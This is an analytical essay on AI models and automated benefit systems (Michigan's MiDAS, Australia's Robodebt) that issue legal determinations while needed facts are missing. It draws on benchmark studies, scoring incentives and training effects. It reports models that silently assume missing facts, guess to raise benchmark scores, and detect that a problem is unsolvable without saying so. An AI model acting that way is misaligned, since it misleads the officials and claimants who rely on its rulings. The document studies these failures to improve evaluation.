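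Together with the all-completions test, these definitions suggest that an adjudicator can decide what to do next by varying the missing facts and the readings of the rule separately. If the outcome changes only with the facts, the adjudicator should ask for them. If it changes only with the reading, someone has to judge or do research. If it changes with both, the adjudicator should ask for the facts first, because the outcome may then be the same under every reading. This method is weak because it needs a list of the reasonable readings, which nobody has and which takes legal judgment to draw up.

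In *Wargon v. Industrial Claim Appeals Office* (Colorado Court of Appeals, 1990), officials disagreed over a vague standard even though the main facts were clear. A clothing store told Shirley Wargon, a salesperson who earned $1,500 a month plus a $200 bonus, that it would replace her salary with a 10 percent commission. She resigned the next day. The hearing officer found that her income would not fall substantially, that the new method was "substantially fair," and that she had acted unreasonably in refusing it. The court awarded her full benefits, concluding that a reasonable employee in her position would find the change substantially less favorable because of the lost security, even if she earned about the same. More fact-finding about her likely commissions would not have resolved the disagreement, which was over how much the amount mattered.

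Legislatures sometimes narrow a vague term by listing what the official must consider. Colorado does this for pay cuts and for "careless or shoddy work," where the agency must consider industry standards and how long the worker had been doing the job satisfactorily. Because these factors are facts, an adjudicator can ask for them, and must decide once they are in the file.

Afane and colleagues would let a language model make such judgments once it has the facts, for example by weighing a claimant's qualifications and the local job market to decide whether a job search was reasonable. This is defensible, since otherwise the system would defer whenever a statute contains the word "reasonable." But if a hearing officer and an appeals court can reach opposite results on the same record, the system should at least mark its answer as a judgment and give the considerations on both sides. An adjudicator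 could then disagree with the judgment without rechecking the facts.

### Missing law

*Wargon* also shows how a vague standard can become a settled rule. The court held that moving from a salary plus bonus to a commission plus bonus is a substantial change in working conditions "as a matter of law." After 1990, an adjudicator with the same kind of case had to look up the answer instead of weighing the question again. A system without the ruling in its document collection would treat the question as open, or might answer it wrongly.

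Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested whether models notice when the authority they need is missing. The test uses CaseHOLD, a dataset of passages from US court opinions. Each passage cites an earlier case, with a blank where the court stated that case's holding (the point of law it decided). The model must pick the right holding from five candidates. Demir added a sixth option, that none of them fits, and in 1,670 of the 5,314 items replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

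Six of the ten models were ordinary generative language models. The other four were "decision models," a type that first appeared in September 2026. They are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing text.

| Model | Type | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when the right one was there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | Decision | 30% | 26% |
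| d1-ultra | Decision | 41% | 10% |
| pplx-decider v1.2 | Decision | 57% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 61% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 38% | 4% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 62% | 7% |
| Mistral Small 2603 | Generative | 65% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 67% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 81% | 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 86% | 2% |

Jev was the most cautious of the ten, but it rejected the correct holding in about a quarter of the items that contained it. A low figure in the first numerical column is therefore not enough to show that a model recognizes missing law. Demir also tested a small open model, Qwen3-8B, before training it on the task. It picked a wrong holding in only 22 percent of the items without a correct one, but it answered "none" in 58 percent of the items that had one.

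Ignorance of the cases probably doesn't explain all of the errors. When Demir showed the strongest models only a case's citation, without the surrounding passage, they still picked its holding about three times in four. The results are limited because the generative models were mostly small, cheap versions running at low reasoning settings, and Demir used only one prompt for each type of model. The test also doesn't cover other ways for law to be missing, such as when a system finds a case that a later court has overruled or one from the wrong state.

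In practice, a system often finds only part of the relevant law. *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) tested this situation with 279 multiple-choice questions based on 22 Korean legal aid consultations. Each question came with all of the statutory provisions needed to answer it, some of them, or only related provisions that did not answer it. The model had to choose the provision that was still missing, or the option that no further law was needed.

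On its "low" reasoning setting, GPT-5 was right on 97 percent of the questions with sufficient law, 76 percent of those with none of the necessary provisions and 65 percent of those with only some. On the "minimal" setting, it scored 89, 75 and 72 percent. Extra reasoning improved accuracy when the law was complete but reduced it when the law was partial. Qwen3 showed the same pattern more strongly. Its reasoning version scored 88 percent on sufficient law, compared with 33 percent for the non-reasoning version, and 65 percent on partial law, compared with 76 percent.

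Jung and colleagues suggest that partial law triggers recall of related provisions from training, so the model fills the gap from memory without detecting that anything is missing. To reduce this reliance on memory, they put unrelated Chinese legal text before the questions. GPT-5's accuracy on partial law rose by up to 4.4 percent at the low setting, while random strings of characters made almost no difference. This is modest evidence for the explanation. The scores also combine two errors, declaring the law sufficient and requesting the wrong provision. The first is worse for an agency because nobody would then look for the missing law.

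### When the law gives no settled answer

Jung and colleagues left out questions on which the law is contested because each item needed a single correct answer. Their benchmark therefore cannot test whether a model can identify questions that have no such answer.

In *When AI Should Refuse to Decide* (2026), Nanda, Marcos and Veiga argue that legal AI systems should be able to report when the law itself leaves a question open, an ability they call "formal irresolution." For instance, three treaties on marine biodiversity impose overlapping duties without fully specifying how they fit together. Better training data would not help, since there is no settled answer for a model to learn. A system that gives one answer anyway has chosen between the readings, and a user who sees only the result does not know there was a choice. Nanda and colleagues think people with legal responsibility for the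 choice should make it. They are especially concerned about small island states and Indigenous communities, which may have no lawyers of their own to point out a more favorable reading.

One proposal is for automated systems to produce three types of output: a definite answer, a presentation of competing obligations, and a warning that the system may have missed something. In the proposal's example, researchers use an Indigenous community's traditional knowledge to collect marine genetic material both inside a country's waters and on the high seas. The duty to give notice before collecting on the high seas is clear, so the system can state it. It is harder to determine whether the community is owed a share of the benefits, because one treaty requires sharing but does not extend to the high seas, and the treaty that covers the high seas leaves its relationship to that duty unresolved. The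 system should therefore set out both sets of obligations and report that their interaction is contested.

Their own evidence raises an objection. In a test they draw on, four language models searched 377 treaty provisions to answer 15 legal questions. The best model had a precision of 0.77 and a recall of only 0.53, so it missed nearly half of the relevant provisions. The misses were concentrated among duties that depend on several overlapping conditions, which is also where the treaties interact most. A system with that record can't reliably tell whether the law is unsettled or whether it failed to find the provision that settles the question. If it reports "the law is unsettled" in the second case, it makes a false statement about the law, which may discourage a person from searching further.

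Their third type of output is meant to deal with this, but they concede that a system in use cannot measure its own recall. They suggest checking whether it has retrieved every article that the retrieved provisions refer to, which would catch some omissions. A more reliable remedy is to have the system assert less, for example "These two provisions conflict, and a search of the following sources found nothing that reconciles them." A lawyer can check that statement. An agency still has to decide the claim, so the question should then go to someone with authority to choose an interpretation.

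### Does quitting count as objecting?

In the pay-cut case, the worker's only recorded protest was to quit within a week. Quitting meets the requirement to object if the requirement is read broadly. A narrow reading requires the worker to protest before leaving, and the file doesn't show whether that happened.

The difficulty here is partly a missing fact and partly a question of law, a combination that falls outside the definitions Fungwacharakorn and colleagues propose. The requirement doesn't count as unmentioned, because one reasonable reading makes it true. It doesn't count as open-textured either, because no reading makes it false unless the worker turns out to have said nothing.

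The narrow reading has a practical purpose, since an employer who hears an objection can reconsider. In *Rulon*, the worker complained to the store owner, who briefly restored her old rate until the store could formally notify her of the reduction.

*Wargon* gives some support to the broad reading. Wargon resigned the day after she heard about the new pay scheme, citing the change, and the Colorado Court of Appeals awarded her full benefits without discussing whether she had protested first. The support is limited because a court's silence on a point does not decide it, and because the court applied a neighboring paragraph of the statute on changes in working conditions. The statute's wording also supports the broad reading. According to vLex's practice guide *Entitlement to Unemployment Insurance Benefits*, a worker who quits because the employer broke a written contract must first have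 exhausted all other remedies. The guide lists no such condition for pay cuts, which suggests that the legislature did not intend to impose one.

The neighboring paragraph might make the objection irrelevant. In *Wargon*, the court noted that a salary reduction may itself be a substantial and unfavorable change in working conditions, which would entitle a worker to full benefits on a separate ground. A system that had retrieved only the paragraph on pay cuts would overlook this ground and report the missing objection as a gap. However, according to the guide, a change is not substantial if the worker's conditions are still similar to those of comparable workers, so the adjudicator would still need to find out whether the employer cut everyone's pay.

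The adjudicator should therefore ask the worker what they said about the new rate before trying to settle the law. An email refusing the rate would count as an objection on either reading. If the worker left without saying anything, the facts on this point are complete, and the adjudicator needs an interpretation of the rule, which further questions to the worker can't provide.

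## How language models rule without the facts

An adjudicator reading the pay-cut file can see that somebody should ask the worker about the new rate. Language models mostly rule on such files without the missing fact. This fault, presumptuousness, is easy to confuse with three better-known ones. The table illustrates all four with invented examples based on the pay-cut case.

| Fault | What goes wrong | In the pay-cut case |
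|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The answer contains a plausible falsehood | The model cites a Colorado regulation that does not exist |
| Overconfidence | The answer is more certain than the evidence allows | The model calls the cut unreasonable "beyond any doubt" |
| Miscalibration | Over many answers, stated confidence does not match the share that are right | The model claims 90 percent confidence and is right 70 percent of the time |
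| Presumptuousness | The model rules although a needed fact is missing | The model finds the worker eligible, and nobody has asked whether the worker objected |

These faults often occur together, but a system can be presumptuous without any of the others. Suppose that, of every 100 workers whose files resemble this one, 70 turn out to be eligible once someone questions them. A system answers "probably eligible, 70 percent" for all 100, and the agency treats each answer as a ruling. The system has invented no facts, and its confidence matches the share of workers who are eligible. But it has still ruled on all 100 without asking the one question that would show which of them are eligible.

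Seventy of those rulings are correct, but all 100 are equally unwarranted because the files did not support them when the system issued them. A worker might later produce an email refusing the new rate, which would show that the ruling in that case was right, but the system did not have that email when it ruled. A reviewer who checked only the outcomes would count 30 failures instead of 100.

Afane and colleagues draw the line in a similar place. Research on calibration, they write, asks how sure a model should be given the available information, and their own question comes earlier: whether there is enough information to answer at all. (They blur the point elsewhere by calling a system "properly calibrated for adjudication" if it rules only when no gaps exist.)

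A missing fact also differs from a gap in the model's knowledge. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) covers three reasons for a model to withhold an answer: the query is ambiguous or incomplete, the question is beyond the model's knowledge, or an answer would be harmful. The Colorado cases are incomplete queries, and more training in the state's law would not supply the missing facts.

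The three reasons for declining may overlap inside a model. Itai and colleagues wrote pairs of questions that differed only in the feature that should make a model decline, and computed the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two versions. Adding or subtracting that difference while a small model was answering made it decline more or less often. Using the difference for one reason also changed how often the model declined for the other two. Training a model to refuse fewer harmless requests might therefore make it less willing to report a missing fact, though nobody has shown this for a legal AI system.

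### Judging a ruling by its warrant

If a correct ruling can still be a bad one, evaluators need to check more than the outcome. In *Position: Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) propose checking whether the law justifies each claim that could affect what the user does. The cited authority has to exist, support the claim, apply to the case, be current, and have the legal status that the AI system attributes to it.

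One example is the deadline for appealing a federal civil judgment, which is normally 30 days but 60 if the United States or a federal agency is a party. A user who lost a case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether the deadline is 30 days. A system that answers yes and cites the 30-day rule is wrong, even though the rule is real and on the right subject.

The answer "You have 30 days" would instead be presumptuous if the user mentioned losing a federal civil case but didn't say who the opponent was. That deadline applies if the opponent was a private company, but not if it was an agency. A warranted answer would give both deadlines and ask who the opponent was.

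Taranukhin and Shwartz call confident advice "epistemic overreach" when legal authority is missing or conflicting, or when the facts are unknown. They would score this separately from the citations, by judging whether the system should have answered, narrowed its claim, asked a question, warned the user, corrected a false premise or abstained. An answer to a high-risk question would get zero on this part of the score if it presented an unsupported deadline or eligibility rule as settled law. A blanket refusal would also score poorly, because it leaves out the points of law that are settled.

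The proposal only partly fits the Colorado problem. In the pay-cut case, the statute supports the legal standard, but facts are missing. Scoring the responses would catch that only if the reviewer already knew which facts were missing, and working that out is most of the difficulty. The pilot is also very small. Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote six prompts and three answers to each by hand, so it demonstrates the labels but doesn't measure how often any model overreaches.

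### The Colorado test

Afane and colleagues measured presumptuousness directly. With the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment, they wrote 250 questions about quits, dismissals for misconduct, availability for work and other parts of the state's unemployment law. Some ask what a provision means, and others describe a worker and ask for a determination. They removed one to four critical facts from a complete scenario in 56 percent of the cases.

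The study put the questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT 5.2 and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about documents a user uploads. Every system received the same legal materials for each question, so differences in access to the law cannot explain the results. A system scored by reaching the right outcome when a case included all the required facts and by withholding a ruling when it did not.

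| System | Correct on incomplete cases | Correct on complete cases | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 30% | 85% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 | 15% | 90% | 48% |
| NotebookLM | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 8% | 84% | 42% |

The four systems applied Colorado law well when they had the facts, but when facts were missing they deferred only 15 percent of the time on average. A benchmark of only complete cases would have ranked GPT 5.2 behind Gemini 3 and NotebookLM, even though GPT 5.2 was the best of the four at detecting missing facts.

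Files that lacked a single fact were especially hard. Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM each deferred on 7 percent of them. GPT 5.2 deferred on 70 percent of the cases that lacked four facts, but almost every other result on incomplete cases was below 35 percent. This is awkward for an agency because a busy supervisor is also likely to mistake a file that lacks one fact for a complete one.

The average also doesn't show the direction of the errors. Sonnet 4.5 found the worker ineligible in 94 of 139 incomplete cases (68 percent). None of those cases contained a disqualifying fact, so each time the model either misread the law or held something against the worker that was not in the file. It deferred in roughly 11 cases, and the remaining cases, about a quarter of the 139, were unwarranted approvals.

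The prompt may have encouraged these rulings. It described each system as an expert, asked for a "clear determination and reasoning in one paragraph," and did not mention that "inconclusive" was an acceptable answer. A new clerk given those instructions might also have ruled. The same models deferred much more often when a longer prompt instructed them to. The baseline scores therefore show how the models respond to ordinary questions, but they are still a concern because most officials will ask questions that way.

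Overall accuracy also depends on the share of test cases that are incomplete. Afane and colleagues cite a study in which real adjudicators sought further facts in 87 percent of claims. If 87 percent of the test cases had been incomplete, and accuracy on each type of case had stayed the same, Sonnet 4.5's overall accuracy would have been about 18 percent instead of 42, and GPT 5.2's about 37 percent instead of 54. These estimates are probably too low, since an adjudicator who asks for more facts does not always need them.

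The Colorado study did not cover the newer models that Anthropic and OpenAI have since released. The nearest results come from other tests. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Google's open model Gemma 4 31B on 96 tax problems, with the statute and the taxpayer's circumstances supplied. After the researchers fixed an error in the scoring program, the models had 91, 87 and 88 acceptable answers, respectively. These results show skill on complete cases, which the older models also had.

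The results are worse when law or facts are missing. In Demir's test of missing case law, Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna usually picked a holding when none was right, and the frontier models on *InsufficiencyBench* did poorly at naming missing facts. Haiku and Luna are small, cheap versions, so their scores may understate what the largest current models can do. Still, presumptuousness clearly persists in models newer than those in the Colorado table.

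### Scoring that rewards guesses

The most developed explanation starts with how developers grade their models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that a typical benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know." A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so any guess that might be right scores better on average than "I don't know." On a yes-or-no question, a coin toss earns an average of half a point.

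"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know." The tenth, WildBench, could give some, but its grading guide may still rank such an answer below one that contains invented facts. Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data, methods and models for release. Guessing raises these scores, so these choices preserve the habit of guessing.

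The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

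The researchers also tried a simple safeguard on four leading models. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Errors fell for all four, but so did accuracy, so a developer judging by accuracy alone would have removed the safeguard.

Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, and according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. This may further encourage models to guess. Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive, because the usual grading still rewards a guess when a search fails to settle the question.

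Kalai and colleagues would tell the model, in the question itself, what a wrong answer costs. If a correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, they set the penalty for an error at t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence the examiner wants. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points, and guessing pays only if the model is more than 75 percent likely to be right.

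This would discourage overconfidence but would not prevent presumptuousness. If t is 0.6 at the invented agency where 70 of 100 similar workers prove eligible, a model should answer "eligible" on every incomplete file, because a 70 percent chance of being right gives it a higher expected score than deferring. To reward a model for asking about the worker's objection, the examiner has to write cases for which "inconclusive" is the correct answer.

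Kalai and colleagues note that common grading methods give no credit for asking for clarification, but their definition of an error leaves out questions whose meaning depends on context the model never received, such as a question about phones from a user who means landlines. Their argument explains well why models seldom decline to answer. Extending it to missing facts in a legal file is reasonable, but goes beyond what they claimed or proved.

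### Training that rewards reaching an answer

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, develop much of their skill by training on problems with known solutions. A program compares the model's final answer with the solution, and training strengthens whatever steps led to a match. If every problem has a solution, training never rewards the model for concluding that the facts are insufficient.

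*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect with 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. One question gives a drug's dose per kilogram for a dog and asks how much to give her, without stating her weight. Others are mathematics and science problems with everything before the final question deleted.

Two reasoning models abstained 24 percent less on average than versions without reasoning training, even in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training targets. The models often invented the missing context. More reasoning generally raised their accuracy on answerable problems but lowered their abstention further. Model size had almost no effect on abstention.

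More direct evidence about the cause comes from Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Together, the later stages improved abstention on several kinds of question, but not on those with missing context. The stage that rewarded checkable answers made abstention worse.

The 24 percent figure rests on only two comparisons, and the models are now old. The scoring also relied on a small language model that agreed with human judgments 88 percent of the time. But later work supports the general finding. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared six reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts, using a prompt that warned of possible missing information. The ordinary versions were, if anything, better at abstaining than at answering, while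 the reasoning versions were clearly worse at abstaining. All the reasoning models tested also abstained less reliably than a group of 83 people who saw a sample of the questions.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then changed the reward so that it also penalized reasoning that continued after the model had established whether crucial information was missing. Four small models retrained this way abstained correctly 14.7 percent more often on average and kept their ability to answer complete questions. About 60 percent of the retraining questions were unanswerable, so the new reward may not explain the whole improvement. Still, the models abstained more once training rewarded it, as one would expect if the earlier rewards had caused the problem.

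The evidence on reasoning before answering is less consistent. In the clinical scoring test by Watanabe and colleagues, GPT-5.2 recognized far more of the undecidable cases when it worked step by step. Prompting a model to go through a score item by item may expose a missing value it would otherwise overlook. But longer reasoning can also give the model more opportunity to justify an assumed value, and *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can internally detect that a problem is unsolvable and still not say so.

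### Filling in the missing fact

When a model gives a presumptuous answer, it has often filled in a missing fact with a plausible one to complete its reasoning. This caused most of the step-by-step errors in the clinical scoring test. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues in which models silently assumed values for omitted facts 41.1 percent of the time.

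Users could guard against this if an answer's wording revealed the assumption. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does. The study took 142 factual questions and removed the person or thing each was about. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open-weight models, which anyone can download, answered both versions of each question.

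The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on about a third of the questions stripped of their subject, and answered the rest. Their error rate on the questions they attempted rose from 39 to 52 percent. The other 48 percent of their answers were correct, and a test that graded only correctness would have passed them. Some of the stripped questions still contained strong hints, and for others the models presumably picked the most likely subject and happened to be right.

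Only 27 of the 471 attempted answers, or 5.7 percent, stated the model's assumptions or noted that context was missing. Hedges such as "I think" appeared in 27 percent of wrong answers to the questions with missing context and 22 percent of wrong answers to the full questions, a difference small enough to be chance. These were trivia questions, and the study included none of the leading commercial models. If the same is true of legal answers, an adjudicator cannot identify the guesses by looking for hesitant language.

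The study also had the scoring problem, because both human raters had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers. Since they made the same mistake, they agreed closely, and the usual check on agreement did not reveal it. A later audit of the labels reclassified 247 replies.

### Answer keys that need missing facts

Legal benchmarks seldom test whether a model will rule without the facts it needs. Lou and Shin argue that the benchmarks use facts that a legal expert has already selected and put in order, whereas people without lawyers often leave out important ones. Afane and colleagues write that five well-known legal benchmarks rest on the assumption that the model has enough information to reach the correct answer.

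Sometimes that assumption is false, and the answer key contains a ruling that the prompt cannot support. Xiao and Cai audited nine public benchmarks in which models apply written rules to cases. They call an expected answer "unsupported" if the rules, question and facts shown to the model do not justify it, and a decision "underdetermined" if that material leaves the outcome open.

In one tax question from LegalBench, a large collection of legal tests, Alice files as head of household and has a taxable income of $97,407 in 2017. The model has to decide whether it follows from section 1(b) of the tax code that she owes $24,056. The correct answer, according to the key, is yes. However, the statute in the prompt ends after "a tax determined in accordance with the following," and the rates that should come next are missing. The worked examples in the prompt do not contain them either.

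The full statute sets the tax at $17,544 plus 31 percent of income above $76,400, for incomes up to $127,500:

17,544 + 0.31 × (97,407 − 76,400) = 24,056.17

The expected answer is therefore right, but nobody could derive it from the prompt. A model can get the point by remembering the rate from its training or by guessing, while a careful model that reports that the rate is missing gets nothing. If the test allows outside knowledge, as Xiao and Cai acknowledge, the item can stay, but it no longer measures whether a model can apply the rules in front of it.

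In another benchmark, RuleArena Tax, the program that computes the official answers needs an entry from a form called Schedule 3. The form is unavailable, so the program substitutes zero in all 300 cases. A third benchmark, PolicyGuardBench, tests whether models can tell if a web agent's actions broke a policy. It contains 279 groups of records in which the model receives identical text for every record in the group, but the expected answers conflict.

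Xiao and Cai chose the benchmarks by judgment and reviewed them with help from language models but without legal or tax experts, so their examples do not show how common such items are. They also did not test whether training or selecting models on these items makes the models guess more. The incentive to guess is the one Kalai and colleagues describe, except that here the guess is the official answer.

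The example closest to unemployment claims comes from ShARC, a dataset in which a model may answer a question about a rule or ask a follow-up question. A person who lives in Minnesota and plans to study nursing asks about qualifying for a benefit program that is open only to Native Americans. Two records contain the same text. In one, the expected response is to ask whether the person is Native American, while in the other it is "No," because a note hidden from the model says the person is not.

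## Why premature determinations are a safety concern

A wrong entry in a benchmark's answer key costs nobody any money, but a ruling by a benefits agency can stop a payment or start the collection of a debt. The argument that presumptuousness is a safety concern has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Automated rulings take effect at scale, so one fault can reach thousands of people before anyone sees a pattern.
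2. An unwarranted ruling looks like a warranted one.
3. The people affected often cannot contest a ruling in time.
4. Officials who review rulings lean on confident outputs.
5. Therefore, systems that rule without the facts cause harm that the ordinary checks miss.

The usual checks on automated decisions are appeals and human sign-off. Much of the evidence on how well these checks work comes from two government systems that were not language models, one in Michigan and one in Australia.

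### Michigan: no reply meant fraud

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), partly to detect benefit fraud. The system compared the wages employers reported with the benefits people had claimed, and sent claimants a questionnaire when the two did not match. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, claimants had 10 days to reply if they had chosen electronic correspondence and 14 if they used paper. If they missed the deadline, the system recorded that they had knowingly misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers also produced a finding of fraud, even when the claimant indicated that the mistake was unintentional.

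The court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence." It ran on logic trees, or fixed branching rules, that the agency had written.

A fraud finding required that the claimant had been overpaid and had intentionally misled the agency, but MiDAS had no programming that could assess intent. Intent was therefore unknown in every file the software decided alone, yet the software recorded it as met. MiDAS did send questions before it ruled, and one of its stages was named "pending fact finding." A sufficiency gate would also have sent questions at that point, but it would not have recorded intent as met when the claimant did not reply.

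The penalty was two to four times the overpayment. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, had collected benefits in the first half of 2013. The questionnaire reached her online account in May 2014, when she was no longer claiming benefits and, she admitted, no longer reading the agency's letters. A year later the agency charged her $7,095 for the alleged overpayment and a penalty of $28,380. When a claimant did not appeal within 30 days, the system issued a payment demand and then moved to intercept tax refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency garnished wages. Afane and colleagues report that at least one person took her own life after the state charged her $50,000 in penalties.

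The error rates quoted for MiDAS measure different things. The Associated Press (2017) reported 93 percent for cases the computer decided alone, a figure from a state review that a member of Congress had requested. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) attributes a figure of 92 percent to the state auditor, who found that only 8 percent of appealed fraud findings were upheld. In *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the Michigan Talent Investment Agency announced that it had reviewed all 62,784 cases in which a person received a fraud penalty and did not appeal. It reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44 percent of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator, for a total of about 44,000 reversals, or 70 percent.

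In most of the reversed cases, the state concluded that the claimants had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud, so a claimant could still owe money after a reversal.

By May 2017, the state had reviewed 14,454 of the cases that had some staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them. An earlier progress report, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), groups those reversals by reason.

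| Reason for the reversal | Share |
|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter | 72% |
| The agency reached the claimant and learned something new | 15% |
| Information had arrived after the decision | 7.5% |
| There had been no overpayment | 5% |
| The hearing system sent the case back | 0.5% |

The first three reasons account for 94.5 percent of the reversals, and all involve a ruling made without a fact that mattered. In the largest group, the missing fact was which weeks the person had worked. Employers had reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over the weeks. After the US Department of Labor disallowed this, the state reversed such findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers often failed to do. Some of these claimants may have worked in weeks for which they claimed benefits, but the findings were still unwarranted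 because the files did not show which weeks they had worked.

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. In a federal settlement in early 2017, the state agreed to suspend collection and review the old findings. Michigan later outlawed fraud determinations based solely on computer-identified discrepancies. By August 2017 the state was refunding more than $20.8 million.

Damages took much longer. Grant Bauserman and others sued in 2015. According to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the class could include only people from whom the agency had first taken money on or after March 9, 2015. The court held 4–3 in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that the plaintiffs could seek damages from the state. In January 2024, more than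 eight years after the system was turned off, a judge approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, as Carr (2024) recounts in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*.

### Australia: income in fortnights without work

Australia's government made a similar inference on a larger scale between July 2015 and November 2019, in a debt recovery program known as Robodebt. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) describes the method. The welfare department took a person's income from tax office records, spread it evenly over the period it covered, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. If the two differed, the person had to explain why. The department recorded a debt if it received no sufficient explanation.

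Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 over the first 13 fortnights of the year and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other 13 and correctly reports that she earned nothing in them.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income she reported while on benefits | – | A$0 |
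| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

Averaging makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 in each fortnight she was out of work and hid A$13,000 in total. If her benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned (a rate simplified for illustration), the department would claim it had overpaid her by A$500 a fortnight, or A$6,500 in all, even though she owes nothing.

Her annual total is correct in both versions, so the calculation could look sound. But it fails the all-completions test, because an income of A$26,000 fits both a year in which she earned nothing while on benefits and a year of steady work that she concealed. She would owe nothing in the first case and a large debt in the second, so the total is not enough to determine whether she owes anything. Steady income was also a poor guess. Income was stable over a financial year for under 3 percent of recipients on youth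 payments and around 5 percent of those on Newstart, the main unemployment benefit at the time, according to The Conversation's *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

According to the court, the government unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. It took the money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

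The Robodebt Royal Commission, a public inquiry, heard 115 witnesses and published its *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* in July 2023, with 57 recommendations. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal," as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission also found that the problem was known from the start. In late 2014, lawyers at the department in charge of social security policy expressed concern that averaging might not fit the legislation, and a policy adviser warned that the resulting debts might be wrong. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few months later did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way the government assessed income would not change.

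The first class-action settlement, in 2021, paid about A$112 million. Documents the inquiry uncovered led to a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, which the court approved in June 2026. It covers a new group of claimants, people who suffered psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, where a Robodebt materially contributed to that death. The court expects the last payments by the end of July 2028, nearly nine years after the program stopped.

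### How far the comparison goes

Both programs did what people had told them to do. Michigan's agency wrote the logic trees, and a consultant had advised it to reverse a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination." Australian officials had received a legal warning. A sufficiency gate would probably not have helped either government, since an agency that wants a default finding can leave the gate out.

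The Michigan and Australian cases show how long unwarranted rulings can last in places with appeals, auditors and independent courts. A language model could make such rulings without anyone having chosen a policy of guessing. Evidence of how often a model rules without the facts comes from tests such as the Colorado one, not from these two cases.

Language models are in some ways more worrying than older systems. Michigan's averaging was a single written rule, so once the federal government disallowed it, the state could reverse the affected findings as a group. A language model may assume a missing date in one file and a missing motive in the next, which leaves no single rule to withdraw. Language models also have advantages. They can write out reasons for the particular case, which an official can check against the file, whereas MiDAS's notices explained why the agency thought it had overpaid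 someone but not why it thought the person had lied. A tool that only drafts recommendations also cannot intercept a tax refund.

### People guess too

Michigan's final review supports the first premise, on scale. The computer-only findings it covers averaged about 60 a day over 22 months, and the software usually issued them at night. But officials also rule on incomplete files, and a critic can fairly ask whether automation makes this problem any worse.

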